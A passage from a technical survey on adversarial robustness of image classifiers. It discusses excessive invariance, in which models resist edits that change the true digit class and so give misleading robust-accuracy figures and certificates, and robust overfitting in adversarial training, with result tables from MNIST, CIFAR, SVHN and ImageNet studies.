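Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on the same new class. At a budget of 0.3, 21% of the automatic edits and 26% of the manual ones succeeded. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. The labellers agreed unanimously on 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

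The next table compares two measurements for four models at a budget of 0.3. The middle column uses the original labels and ordinary attacks. The last column gives the share of edits where the model agreed with the new label, counting only edits that changed people's answers. ABS and Binary-ABS are defences from earlier work.

| Model | Measured robust accuracy | Agreement with people after a label-changing edit |
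|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| PGD-trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% |

The order is reversed except for the tie at the bottom. The last column is based on few pictures, but Tramèr and colleagues saw the same trend when they trained networks at a range of budgets. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often.

Certification didn't help. One model had a proof that it classified at least 87% of the test digits correctly under every L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic edits within that limit, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's new labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 manual edits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. People changed their answers on 37% of the automatic edits and 88% of the manual ones, so a model that never changed its answer would score about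 the same. The proof is valid, but it concerns the original labels.

An ordinary attack suite can't detect this failure, however many attacks it contains. FGSM, Square Attack and a certificate all compare the model's prediction with the original label. If an attack turns a 3 into a 5, the software therefore counts a prediction of "3" as correct and "5" as an error. On the 50 digits altered by hand, a model whose predictions always matched people's labels could have a robust accuracy of at most 12% at a budget of 0.4, so a much higher figure at that budget is a sign of a fault.

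Tramèr and colleagues attribute such models' good performance on ordinary test digits to "overly robust" features, and their formal example closely resembles the background patch. The true class is the sign of a feature $x_1$ with size 1/2. Another feature, $x_2$, has size 1 and is almost unrelated to the class in general. But datasets are curated, and in one of them $x_2$ might match the class about 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ then keeps about 95% accuracy under L-infinity changes of up to 0.99. Changes that large can always flip $x_1$, and with it the true class, so an attacker who changes $x_1$ can make the classifier wrong every time. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a feature of this kind. It predicts the digit 8 fairly well and survives changes of 0.4, but people would not define an 8 by it.

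The unwanted invariance extends beyond the training budget, so the problem isn't limited to networks trained at budgets as large as 0.3 or 0.4. A digit network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on edits of 0.3 or more. Training on rotated and shifted digits as well reduced the problem, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended one. It is fair to object that these budgets are too large to tell us much about results at 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 limit. That is about 0.03, and a change that small rarely turns a ship into a frog. The evidence from colour pictures that Tramèr and colleagues cite also involves larger changes. A change of 25/255 could reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and one of 16/255 could make an ImageNet cat look like a printed shower curtain.

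In the inversion experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, images with nearly the same features in a robust network usually looked alike, which is evidence in favour of robust networks. Tramèr and colleagues treat this as a separate question because they studied networks' final answers under bounded changes to the input, not their internal features. A network's internal features could reflect the change when a 3 is turned into a 5, even if its answer is still "3".

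Exposing the fault requires editing inputs enough to change their correct label while staying within the claimed budget, having people who have not seen the originals relabel them, and counting how often the model agrees with the new labels. Finding suitable edits is slow, and in these experiments manual editing worked better than the algorithm at a budget of 0.4. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search that changes an image's representation as much as possible while keeping one unit's response steady. This search could suggest edits, but only people can judge whether the class has changed.

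### Robustness that stays with the training pictures

A network can also be much more robust on the pictures it trained on than on new ones from the same source. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. In ordinary training, developers usually train for as long as possible because test performance tends to keep improving. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, however, robust accuracy on test pictures peaked shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate and then declined, while robust accuracy on the training pictures kept rising.

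The table compares the network at its best point during training with the network at the end. All figures are for test images, with PGD as the attack. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, best point | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
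| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the first three datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell by 6.6 to 8.2 points, so the loss of robustness did not show in clean accuracy. The ImageNet figures come from further training of a network released by others, and they fluctuated much more.

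A stronger attack on the training pictures is enough to reveal catastrophic overfitting. But robust overfitting occurs under the same attack that the developers used in training, and Rice and colleagues point out that it can't be detected on the training pictures. Consistent results on those pictures would be correct, but they would be little evidence of how the model performs on new ones.

This is the weakest of the three objections to the inference, because researchers normally measure robust accuracy on test pictures, and a defender can fairly say that the premise was always about those. The case still matters for anyone who trains and evaluates on the same small collection, and it affects comparisons between methods. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, reached 57.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly above the best published TRADES result of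 56.6% under the same attack. Much of the apparent progress since plain PGD training had come from stopping training at the right time.

Using the test set to choose when to stop training overstates the result. Held-out data avoid this problem with little loss of accuracy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and chose the stopping point with the best robust accuracy on them. With a smaller network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% at the stopping point that was best in hindsight. But held-out pictures from the same source would not reveal that the background classifier relies on the patch, because the patch matches the class in 95% of them too.

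Larger networks were more robust on test images but still overfitted. Weight penalties and common data augmentation methods did no better than early stopping. Combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images, labelled by a standard classifier, raised robust accuracy to 59.8%.

Robust overfitting persists in recent work. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows it on CIFAR-10 and finds it milder at a perturbation budget of 2/255 than at larger ones. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a central failure of adversarial training and says that early stopping and averaging a network's weights only partly relieve it. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple models. However, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports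 that robust overfitting disappeared when the attacker and the trainer optimised different objectives.
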